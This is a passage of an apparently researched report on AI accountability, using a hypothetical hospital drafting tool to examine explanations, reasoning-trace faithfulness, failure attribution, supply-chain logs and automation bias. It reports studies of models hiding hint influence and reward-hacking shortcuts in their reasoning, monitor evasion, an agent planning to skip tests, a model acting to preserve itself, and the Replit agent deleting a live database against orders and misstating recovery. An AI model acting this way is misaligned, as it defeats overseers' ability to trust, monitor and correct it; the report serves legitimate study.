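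Bordt and colleagues argue that bad faith is only part of the problem, because a complicated model has no single correct explanation for one decision. The company that provides the explanation can pick from many defensible ones, and the person who receives it cannot tell that a choice was made. They consider post-hoc explanations useful in cooperative settings, where everyone wants the system to work, but pointless or even harmful in adversarial ones, such as a refused loan. Their technical argument is about tables of personal data, but free text gives a company at least as many variations to choose from.

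They consider medical diagnosis partly cooperative, because a company that makes skin cancer detection software will work closely with the doctors who use it. The hospital case was cooperative until the patient fell ill. After that, the vendor would be defending itself against a patient's claim with an explanation feature designed to help doctors. Investigators therefore have some reason to prefer an explanation the software stored on the day of the visit to one the vendor generated after receiving a lawyer's letter, although the vendor also chose the method and settings for the stored explanation.

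Bordt and colleagues argue that having an independent examiner check the explanations would not solve this. The examiner could at best confirm that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and would usually learn more by testing the system's decisions directly. For anyone unwilling to leave companies this discretion, they see no solution except to forbid black-box models and require ones that people can interpret. A tool built on a large language model would fail that requirement.

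### Do reasoning traces mention what changed the answer?

A reasoning trace seems more promising because it was produced at the time and the vendor did not select it afterwards. Researchers call a trace faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer. They usually test this by planting a hint in a question, keeping the cases in which the hint changes the answer, and counting how many of those traces mention the hint.

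*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the 2025 experiment that later studies followed. Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including an answer suggested by someone in authority and information that the model should not have had. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model from Anthropic, acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning traces that left out the hint's influence were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so a longer trace was not a sign of candour.

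Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a much newer model than DeepSeek-R1. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for those that appealed to someone's opinion.

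These percentages are less certain than they look because they depend on how one judges whether a trace "acknowledges" a hint. Young reports that three automated ways of judging this gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. For hints based on someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance would predict.

The final answer shown to the user is less informative than the reasoning trace. *Lie to Me* and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) both report that words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Counting words is a crude measure, because a text can mention a professor's opinion without disclosing that the model relied on it, but the gap is large. The hospital's log contains only the final draft. If the vendor or the model company stored the reasoning, investigators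 should ask for the full text, since some companies give their customers only a summary.

An investigator can estimate roughly how much weight to give a trace. Suppose that reruns, as in the comparison of the two templates, put the probability that the new template caused the bad draft at 0.67, or odds of two to one. Suppose also that an instruction appears in the trace 40% of the time when it changed the answer and 10% of the time when it did not. Finding the instruction in the trace multiplies the odds by 40/10 and raises the probability to 0.89. Not finding it multiplies the odds by 60/90 and lowers the probability only to 0.57, so the vendor would gain little from pointing out that its edit never appears in the trace. The hint tests supply only the first of the two rates, because they count only cases in which the hint changed the answer. Investigators would have to measure the second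 on the vendor's own tool.

### How training can silence a trace

Companies train reasoning models by rewarding them for good results, and models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn the reward, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing it. If the training also penalises a model for writing about shortcuts, the model may learn to keep taking them without writing about them.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened by accident at Google, when a penalty for shortcuts also reached a model's written reasoning. The figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of forum posts. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose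 by 26%, while mentions of them in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

The run was small, and it involved shortcuts in training rather than a missed nodule. Still, it shows that the same kind of trace can become less informative while its style stays the same. The patient's lawyers cannot detect this from the log. They would have to ask the model company whether any penalty or reward had affected the model's reasoning during training, and the company might not have noticed.

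Other developments could weaken traces further. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because no test for it existed yet. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do some of its thinking outside the usual written sequence. If so, even a complete trace from Astra would cover less of its thinking.

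### When a trace is informative

Shah and Farquhar (2026) make the case for traces in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, on behalf of a safety team at Google DeepMind. They accept that traces are often unfaithful, but say this tends to happen on easy tasks, where the model could have reached the answer without writing anything down. They argue that on a task that takes long reasoning, the model needs the text to get the answer right, so the text must contain the information the answer depends on. The team tested this argument and found that models struggled to evade a monitor when they needed to reason in writing. Shah and Farquhar add that the argument shows only that the information is in the trace, not that people will understand it, although in practice models tend to reason in ordinary language.

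Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose trace during an evaluation contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. An outsider who saw only the finished work would not have guessed the plan as quickly.

By this argument, the trace behind the hospital's draft deserves little trust, because matching a 9 mm nodule to a three-month scan takes a single lookup, which a modern model can do without writing out any steps. The trace would deserve more trust if the tool had compared measurements from eight earlier scans and calculated how fast the nodule was growing.

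Investigators can test whether a reasoning trace affected the answer. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short, or inserted mistakes into it, and checked whether the answer changed. In the hospital case, the model company could delete the sentence about findings that need action, let the model continue, and repeat this a few hundred times. If the drafts are as bad as before, the sentence probably did not affect them.

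Some uses of a trace do not require it to be faithful. If the trace mentions a 9 mm nodule that the model left out of the plan, that line of the scan report almost certainly reached the model, so whoever maintained the transfer software is no longer a suspect. This holds even if the trace misstates why the model left the nodule out.

### Asking the model why it did something

People often ask a chatbot to explain a mistake, but the model keeps no memory of the computation that produced its earlier answer. It reads the conversation so far, including the question, and writes a likely continuation, which can sound like a confession. If the vendor asks its tool 14 months later why it omitted the follow-up, a different version of the model may write the reply.

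In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that an AI coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. When he asked about it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked", and news headlines repeated this as the reason. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he then restored it. In response, Replit announced that it would separate the databases its agents use for development from the live ones, which pointed to a more useful cause, the agent's access to the live database. An inquiry that accepted the agent's explanation would have blamed the agent, which cannot be at fault, and missed a decision about access that people at Replit had made.

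In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers found a clearer mismatch between a model's explanation and its computation when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum and another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the standard method of adding the digits and carrying the one, presumably because it had learned that description from human writing about arithmetic.

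People, too, are often wrong about the reasons for their own decisions, as Nisbett and Wilson showed in a 1977 paper that *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez and Kortz, 2017) cites. But a doctor who explains a decision in court at least took part in it, and a lawyer can cross-examine the doctor about what happened that day. Asking a chatbot further questions only produces more of the same kind of text as its first explanation.

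### Giving reasons without opening the model

Doshi-Velez and Kortz, who wrote for a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, are more hopeful about explanation than Bordt and colleagues. They point out that the law does not ask a human decision-maker to describe the signals in his neurons. It asks how certain factors affected the outcome, and an explanation of an AI system can do the same without anyone reading the network's numbers. On their account, an explanation should answer at least one of these questions:

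- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

Their example is a lender suspected of racial discrimination. An examiner submits the same application with only the applicant's race changed. If the outcome changes, the law needs no further explanation, and the lender's trade secrets stay secret. They recommend that designers store the data from each decision so that someone can probe it later. They would also treat the explanation tool as separate from the system it explains, so that an examiner can vary the inputs slightly and measure how often the tool correctly predicts the system's outputs.

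They acknowledge that the method has limits. An examiner can easily change a box marked "race", but changing the gender of a face is harder because it requires a second face that differs only in gender. Even if race is left out of the data, a system can reconstruct it from details such as shopping habits. They also expected difficulty in litigation, where the relevant factors usually emerge only after the harm. In 2017 that was a serious obstacle, because a system trained on fixed categories could not answer a question about a new one. It is a smaller obstacle for the drafting tool, because its input is ordinary text that investigators can edit.

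The disagreement with Bordt and colleagues is narrow. Both papers favour varying the inputs and observing the outputs, but they differ on whether a company's own account of a decision adds anything to that. In a dispute, it matters more who chooses the variations. If the vendor runs 50 tests and discloses three, the patient's lawyers are in the same position as if the vendor had written the explanation itself. If a neutral expert picks the tests, or each side names some in advance, the vendor has far less to choose from.

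Like the comparison of the two templates, such a test needs the original model version, the complete input and many runs. The change also has to be realistic. Swapping the new template for the old one is realistic because the vendor used both, but deleting half of the scan report may produce a text unlike anything the tool normally receives, and we might learn little from the result about the tool's normal behaviour.

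### Explanations as hypotheses

The advice from Ezell and colleagues to treat a reasoning trace as a lead to test suits every other kind of explanation too. Suppose the trace for the patient's draft cites the vendor's new instruction and adds that a nodule described as probably benign needs no action. This makes predictions that could fail:

- bad drafts should become rarer if investigators restore the old template;
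- they should also become rarer if investigators delete "probably benign";
- other patients' nodules should have disappeared from drafts since the edit, especially those that radiologists had described in reassuring words.

If all three hold, the case against the vendor rests on the tests and the other patients' records, and the trace showed investigators where to look. If the old template produces just as many bad drafts, investigators should drop the explanation, however reasonable it sounds.

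Shah and Farquhar describe an inquiry of this kind into a model that had behaved as though it were trying to preserve itself. Their team found that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour. This finding matters a great deal for blame, because people write instructions and can write them carelessly.

Reading an AI system's trace before the records may also lead investigators to trust the system too much. Shah and Farquhar report that when people checked an AI system's factual claims, evidence the AI had gathered helped them a great deal, but adding its reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and lower their accuracy. It would be safer for investigators to list the possible causes from the records before reading the trace.

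Like a displayed confidence score, an explanation that was on the doctor's screen at the time is evidence of what the doctor saw. If the draft came with the false line "no findings need action", the doctor could cite that line as a reason for not opening the scan report, and the patient's lawyers could ask the vendor why its software displayed an untested assurance.

Investigators cannot run these tests if the model or the old template no longer exists. Being the only evidence left does not make the explanation more reliable. An honest expert would call it a suggestion about the cause and say which test would have confirmed it. Whether a court would let the expert present it is a separate legal question.

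## Can the record show which component or company failed?

The drafting tool discussed so far has one model and one template. In many other products, one program fetches documents, one model writes, another checks the writing, and ordinary software formats the result. Different companies may run these components. After a failure, engineers want to know which component to repair, so they try to identify from a log which component, and which step, caused the failure. They call this failure attribution. A patient's lawyers ask a similar question in order to assign blame, and the engineers' methods are less suited to that purpose.

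### The decisive step

Suppose the vendor's tool works in four logged steps:

1. Software fetches the scan report, including the line about the nodule.
2. A drafting model writes the plan and leaves the nodule out.
3. A second model reads the draft and approves it.
4. Formatting software puts the draft on the doctor's screen.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the decisive step as the earliest point from which every feasible continuation of the run ends in failure. Under this definition, two runs with identical logged outputs can have different decisive steps, depending on the second model's job. If its only job is to correct spelling, the decisive step is step 2. If its job is to compare the draft with the scan report, the tool could still have recovered after step 2, so the decisive step is step 3 and the blame moves from the drafting model to the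 checker.

A model told to correct spelling might conceivably notice a missing nodule, but Chen and colleagues don't count that continuation as "feasible" because they include only recoveries that some component had the responsibility to make. Identifying their decisive step is therefore partly a judgement about duties, and an investigator needs the tool's design documents or the checker's instructions to make it.

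An earlier definition gives a different answer. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, they pick the earliest. In the example, this selects step 2 whatever the checker's job was, because a correct draft at step 2 would have reached the doctor either way.

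Neither label establishes who is legally liable. If the checker had the duty to compare, correcting either step 2 or step 3 would have made the draft correct, so both are but-for causes, and naming one does not clear the other. A doctor was also supposed to review the draft after step 4. If that review counts as a duty to catch errors, the decisive step under Chen and colleagues' definition becomes the doctor's click. A vendor could therefore shift the label from its own software to its customer's staff by writing "the clinician verifies every draft" into its terms.

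### How well do judges find the culprit?

Researchers test failure attribution by asking experts to label the culprit in logs of failed runs, then checking whether a language model, called the judge, names the same one. Zhang and colleagues built the first such collection of logs, Who&When, from 127 systems of cooperating AI agents that had failed to answer questions requiring web searches or work with files. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failures. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed. The judges' highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

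Those logs contained what the agents wrote but not what they were given to read. Chen and colleagues found that for at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, a developer could not reliably identify the culprit from such a log. They then collected 220 failures from three other sets of runs, with every prompt, message and tool result recorded, and removed parts of the record to see how much worse the judge performed.

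| What the judge had | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full log | 66% | 30% |
| Full log and replay | 67% | 33% |

Removing the inputs alone cut step accuracy from 30% to 19%, and removing the system description alone cut it to 23%. The hospital's log has the scan report and the draft but not the template or the checker's instructions, so it lacks much of both the inputs and the system description. Even with the full log, the judge identified the wrong component in about one case in three.

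For the replay, the judge named up to three suspect steps, re-ran the system from each with a corrected input, and watched the next three steps. Chen and colleagues did not run the tasks to the end, because correcting one step often failed to make the whole task succeed. Their replay shows that a step went wrong locally, but not that it was a but-for cause of the failure.

The judge also tended to find late errors more easily than early ones. In one of the three systems, it found 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of the run but only 8% of those in the first third. Early planning mistakes do not look like mistakes until they cause a later failure. In the hospital case, this would make those who acted early, such as the vendor's engineers, less likely to be blamed than those closest to the harm.

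The experts' labels are uncertain too. Before they discussed their differences, the annotators in this study had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently marked every step that had caused a failure in 289 logs differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one of its examples, one analyst thinks the system should have searched the web first and another thinks it was reasonable to start by writing code, so they blame different steps. Opposing experts in a lawsuit could disagree in the same way without either being careless or dishonest.

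In and colleagues argue that the judges scored poorly largely because the answer keys allow only one culprit. When they ran language models several times on the same log, the range of answers matched the range among the experts. This is a fair objection to the low scores, but it doesn't help a court much, because someone else must still choose among several defensible culprits.

### Newer models and methods

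Recent models do much better than those of 2025. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Who&When logs. The best score for finding the exact step at fault was 52% on short logs, which averaged nine steps, and 39% on long logs, which averaged 29. The best score for identifying the agent at fault was 67% on short logs and 82% on long ones. The percentages imply that there were only 28 long logs, so 39% means 11 of them, and the true rate for finding the step in long logs could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 58%.

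Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to read the internal activations of small open models, and it often found the faulty step when the model's own answer was wrong. For one seven-billion-parameter model, the classifier was right on 48% of the short logs, compared with 14% for the best way of asking the model directly. Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from failing to extract information the model already contains, which further work could fix.

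Finding the original mistake in a long record remains difficult. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,140 failures, labeled by people, in which the original mistake came a median of 48 steps before the end. The best of five existing methods, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the exact step 13% of the time, and the paper's own method found it 24% of the time.

Reported scores are far higher for methods trained for this task. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (*ASCon*, 2026) trained a model that found 63% of faulty steps in an automatically labelled collection, about twice the rate of the general-purpose DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In November, Duan, Li and colleagues (*RecordRoute*, 2026) reported 91% on 6,257 failures. RecordRoute learns which words and word fragments distinguish the faulty step from the others in the same log, without using a language model.

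The 91% figure comes from failures that researchers created by planting one error in a run. On the naturally occurring failures collected by Chen and colleagues, RecordRoute found 27% of the steps and ASCon 19%. On another set of natural failures, RecordRoute's first choice was right 37% of the time, but the right step was among its first three choices 78% of the time, which is good enough to tell an investigator where to begin reading.

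### Why planted errors are easy to find

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) explains much of the gap. In one set of 311 planted failures, from an agent that plays a text game, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error in all but one run. Always blaming the last step that contained reasoning would have been right 99.7% of the time, regardless of what the reasoning said. Two models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored almost 100%. When the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error, without moving the error, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1, without this training, scored 59% on the original logs and fell by only four points.

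The same pattern appeared elsewhere. A classifier that saw only the words of the current turn found 66% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of planted errors and 55% of natural ones. On a third collection, where the task is to list all the faulty agents, simply listing every agent scored 49.2% on the usual measure, against 50.0% for GPT-4.1. The position of a mistake can also help identify it, so *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports each score as the gain over a guess based on position alone.

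If the vendor's expert tells a court that an attribution tool is 91% accurate, the patient's lawyers should ask whether it was tested on real failures or planted errors. A tool with that score on planted errors might be right about one real failure in four. Some developers already discourage using these tools to assign blame. The ethics statement in *DCFA* (2026), which presents another attribution method, describes the method as a diagnostic aid that should not be used to automate judgement or accountability.

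### Reading a log is not testing a cause

Most of these methods assign blame by reading a finished log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading alone cannot separate a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They cite an earlier study of agent failures in which checking failures were also frequent in successful runs. If the hospital's second model approves careless drafts every day and most patients come to no harm, its failure to object in this log is weaker evidence that it caused the harm than it seems.

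One remedy researchers propose is to restore the system to the moment before the suspected step, change only the suspected cause, and let the system continue. They surveyed 41 papers on why agents fail and found at most three that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent from there.

Restoring the state can go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not recorded how far the random number generator had advanced. Once they included this, every copy matched the original. The final result was the same in every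 run, so checking only outcomes would not have revealed the problem.

Investigators of the four-step tool should therefore first restart it at step 2 with nothing changed and compare the result with the log. If the drafting model is hosted and varies from run to run, they would have to compare the spread of many restarts. Only then can they learn something by correcting the draft at step 2, or giving the second model different instructions, and seeing what reaches the screen.

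### What the tests leave out

The collections consist of failed test tasks, such as finding a fact online or repairing a piece of software, and most tasks have one labelled culprit. Nobody was injured, no doctor stood between the system and the outcome, and the investigator could usually see the whole log. In many of the tests, the judge also had the correct answer to the task. The log-reading judge that Chen and colleagues used found the right step 30% of the time with that answer and 26% without it. The patient's lawyers can find the correct answer in the hospital's protocol, which sets out what the draft should have recommended.

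A collection in which every failure has a culprit also cannot show whether a judge would admit that nobody was at fault. According to *AUDITA*, ordinary judges always named someone, even for records modelled on genuine accidents. That would be a serious flaw in a blame inquiry, because sometimes nobody is at fault.

*AUDITA* replaces the single name with a grade for each party. The method discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then looks for a smallest set of commands, X, that would have had to be different to prevent the harm, sometimes with a set of other facts, W, held as they were. Each member of X receives the grade

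ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where |X| and |W| are the numbers of items in the two sets. Suppose the patient already had a repeat scan booked, and two programs each sent a cancellation. Stopping one of them would not have saved the booking but stopping both would, so each gets 1/2. In the four-step example, if the checker had the duty to compare, correcting either the draft or the check would have been enough, and each gets 1. The grades are not shares of the blame and need not add up to one.

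A high grade does not by itself establish fault. *AUDITA* follows negligence law in treating duty, breach, causation and harm separately, and it never finds a party culpable if that party kept to its registered duties, however much its actions contributed. This protects an innocent component that others have manipulated, but it also gives whoever registers the duties considerable influence over who can later be found at fault. For example, if the vendor never registered a duty for the second model to compare drafts with scan reports, the model breaches no duty by failing to flag a mismatch.

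The guarantees hold only if the system can be re-run exactly, the parties influence one another only through the recorded channel, and nobody steals the digital keys that sign the messages. For example, the record would not include a phone call in which a hospital manager asks the vendor for shorter drafts.

### When each company holds part of the log

All this assumes that one investigator has the whole log, but in the hospital case the entries are split between the hospital, the vendor and the model company. A company can often see little of a supply chain beyond the firms it has contracts with. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) recounts that Cobbe and colleagues named this limit the "accountability horizon" in 2023. The hospital has a contract with the vendor, and the vendor has one with the model company, so the model company may not know that the hospital exists.

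Even if all three handed over their entries, someone would have to match them. Suppose the hospital's log shows the draft arriving at 10:42:07. The vendor serves many hospitals and sends the model company five requests a second. If the two companies' clocks can differ by up to four seconds either way, 40 requests fall within the window. Comparing hashes would not help, because the vendor puts the scan report inside a template, so the text the model received differs from the text the hospital sent.

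A shared identifier is an easy way to solve this. The hospital's software gives each draft a code, the vendor copies the code into its request to the model company, and all three store it. Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail to record each handoff between organisations as a separate event, and to remain useful when some parties disclose only part of their records. But all three organisations have to agree on the code before the patient's visit, because nobody can add it afterwards.

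What each company can record depends on the logging interface, the point where one company's software passes data to another's. Chen and colleagues built their collection by placing a small program between each agent system and its language model to copy every request and response without altering the agents. The vendor could do the same at its boundary with the model company, and would then not depend on the model company's records. The hospital could not, because that traffic never crosses its network.

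An identifier links entries, but without a court order, access to them depends on contracts. A careful hospital would require the vendor to keep old templates for as long as the hospital keeps medical records, announce changes, and release a named patient's entries after an incident. The vendor would need matching terms from the model company, at least for the exact model version and the request's identifier. A small vendor may be unable to negotiate these terms and so unable to promise them to the hospital.

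Companies also have reasons to withhold information. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that knowledge of risks stays within individual firms, most likely because of commercial confidentiality, and so does not reach the user who is supposed to manage those risks. A vendor that regards its prompt templates as trade secrets will not want them in a hospital's files.

As a compromise, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) proposes lineage attestations, in which a company signs a machine-readable claim about what its product was built from without revealing the details. The vendor could attest that template 14 replaced template 13 on a certain date, and that it had run both on 500 old scan reports, while keeping the wording to itself. But existing formats are poorly suited to steps that vary from run to run or combine several inputs, and companies have no convention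 on what each of them attests, in how much detail, and who may see it. A signature also proves only who made the claim. The attestation would look just as good if the 500 reports contained no nodules. A false attestation, however, would be strong evidence against the vendor.

Contracts cannot always secure another company's records. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems of AI agents by who governs them. One organisation may control all the agents, several may operate under agreed rules, or agents may interact on the open internet with no central authority. If the hospital's scheduling agent dealt with an insurer's agent under a joint agreement, that agreement could require both sides to log the exchange. If it dealt with an unknown company's agent online, the hospital would have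 its own records and perhaps no way to obtain the other company's.

### When every part met its specification

A complete, joined record may show no faulty component. Suppose the radiologists at this hospital never write "repeat scan in three months" because the hospital's protocol sets the interval by the size of the nodule. The vendor tested its new template on reports from other hospitals, where radiologists do write such recommendations, and told the model to list only findings that need action. The model left out a nodule because the report gave no action for it. The record would show that the radiologist followed the protocol, the template passed its tests, and the model followed its instruction.

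Reid and colleagues describe the same kind of problem among AI agents, where failures can arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls reach. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* adds that such a risk may not appear until the customer starts using the product. It calls assigning responsibility for the whole to one member of the chain "doctrinally incoherent", and suggests that the analysis should include everyone who helped create or increase the risk.

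Investigators could reveal the mismatch with two experiments. They would add the missing recommendation to the scan report and run the tool, then restore the original report and run the tool with the old template. If each change produces a correct draft on its own, the radiologists' convention and the vendor's instruction are both but-for causes. Under the definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues, there would be no culprit, because the definition starts from a mistake and nobody made an obvious one. To blame either party for its contribution to the harm, an investigator would have to show that it should have known about the other's practice.

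The evidence for that probably lies outside the log of the patient's visit. The hospital may have sent the vendor sample reports before installing the tool. If it sent 200 and none spelled out a follow-up scan, the vendor had evidence of the mismatch in its own files before it wrote the template. If the vendor asked for samples and the hospital never sent any, the hospital needs to explain why.

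## What does the record show about the person who followed the advice?

The hospital's log contains far better evidence about the doctor than about either company. Its precision can make the case against the doctor look stronger than it is, because a log of clicks shows little about what the doctor read, knew or was free to do.

### What a user-action log holds

A user-action log is the part of the audit trail that records what was on the screen, how long it stayed there and what the person did with it. In the hospital case, the most useful entry would show whether and when the doctor opened the scan report. If the doctor opened it at 10:15 and the draft appeared at 10:42, that would help explain the quick click, but it would also mean that the doctor had enough information to notice the missing nodule. If the doctor never opened the report, the patient's lawyers would say that the doctor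 trusted the tool without looking at the evidence.

Timestamps measure how long a window was open, so a draft left on the screen for five minutes while the doctor examined the patient would look like a careful review. The log also leaves out anything the doctor learned another way, such as in a phone call from the radiologist, and it usually leaves out the number of patients waiting. It also doesn't show whether the doctor could realistically have refused. If rejecting a draft meant typing a new plan from scratch, or if managers questioned doctors who rejected too many, each acceptance would still look like a free choice in the log.

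### What the 11 seconds can prove

Adults read English silently at roughly 240 words a minute, or 44 words in 11 seconds. If the draft was 200 words long, it would have taken about 50 seconds to read, so the doctor cannot have read every word. The doctor could still have looked straight at the follow-up line, which is a sensible place to look first. A 300-word scan report takes about 75 seconds to read, so the doctor did not read that between the draft's appearance and the click. This assumes that the clock started when the draft first appeared and that the doctor, not a colleague using the same login, clicked.

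The doctor's earlier decisions may be more informative. Suppose the doctor had accepted 200 previous drafts about findings that needed follow-up and had edited none of them. If 2% of such drafts omitted the follow-up, as the old template did in the rerun example, we would expect about four to be wrong. The chance that none was wrong is 0.98^200, or under 2%. The doctor would probably have been approving bad drafts for some time, which is much better evidence of a failure to check than one quick click. It also raises the question of why nobody at the hospital had noticed.

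Colleagues' review times are also relevant, but they don't establish what a careful doctor would have done. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners liable for going to sea without working radios, although most of the industry did the same. American courts have traditionally given common practice more weight in medicine, but a hospital would still have trouble arguing that a review too short to read the draft was the profession's considered standard.

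### How often do people accept wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and overlook evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of its size. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

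| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Real tools should be wrong less than 30% of the time, so these percentages do not apply directly to a hospital. But a lower error rate can make each error harder to catch, because people stop looking for errors they rarely see.

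Training in AI doesn't stop doctors from being misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT's advice on six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors averaged 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, although they were free to ignore the advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the errors lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 23 percentage points.

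*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate when the AI was wrong than when they worked without it. The review also reports that junior staff and non-specialists accept wrong output more often, that people defer more when output is harder to check, and that showing explanations does not reliably help.

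The doctor's lawyers would use these results to argue that most competent doctors would have made the same mistake. The comparison is imperfect because rating a mammogram is a difficult judgement, while the hospital's doctor only had to open a report and find the words "9 mm nodule". The evidence on checking is more useful to the lawyers, and it also bears on the vendor's conduct. If the vendor's screen put the scan report beside the draft, the doctor had little excuse for missing the nodule. If the doctor had to leave the tool and search another system, the vendor had made over-reliance more likely.

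### How jurors judge a doctor who worked with AI

In June 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in *NEJM AI* on how laypeople judge radiologists who use AI. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after delayed treatment. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either found or missed the abnormality, and participants either were or were not told its error rates.

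| Version of the brain-bleed case | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results were wrong | About a third |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly three-quarters |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time. Each group had 130 to 260 people, depending on whether each person judged one case or both. At that size, the gap between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 50% and nearly three-quarters is too large to be. Information about error rates also helped radiologists who had contradicted the AI. Bernstein attributes this to people's assumption that AI gets everything right.

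A finding by the AI is a fair reason to expect more care from the radiologist, but how strong a warning it gives depends on how often the tool raises false alarms. If half of its findings are wrong, a radiologist who looks again and disagrees may be acting reasonably, and jurors who hear only that "the AI found it" cannot know that. An audit trail that records the AI's finding for one patient but not its error rate over thousands of patients omits the number that changed these jurors' minds.

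Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 300 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When jurors learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, after the flag, 75% found fault, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. Hospital logs of the order in which radiologists see the scan and the AI's result could therefore provide evidence in the radiologists' favour. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice also helps when the AI misses the abnormality.

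In the hospital case, the tool missed the nodule, which by itself might make jurors more lenient toward the doctor. But the radiologist's report listed the nodule, and a jury might well treat that report as a warning the doctor ignored, even if it never appeared on the doctor's screen.

Results like these also give doctors a reason to follow AI advice. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow even unusual advice are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think. A doctor who fears being sued would notice that a log makes a mistaken refusal easy to find.

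### Reading the log backwards

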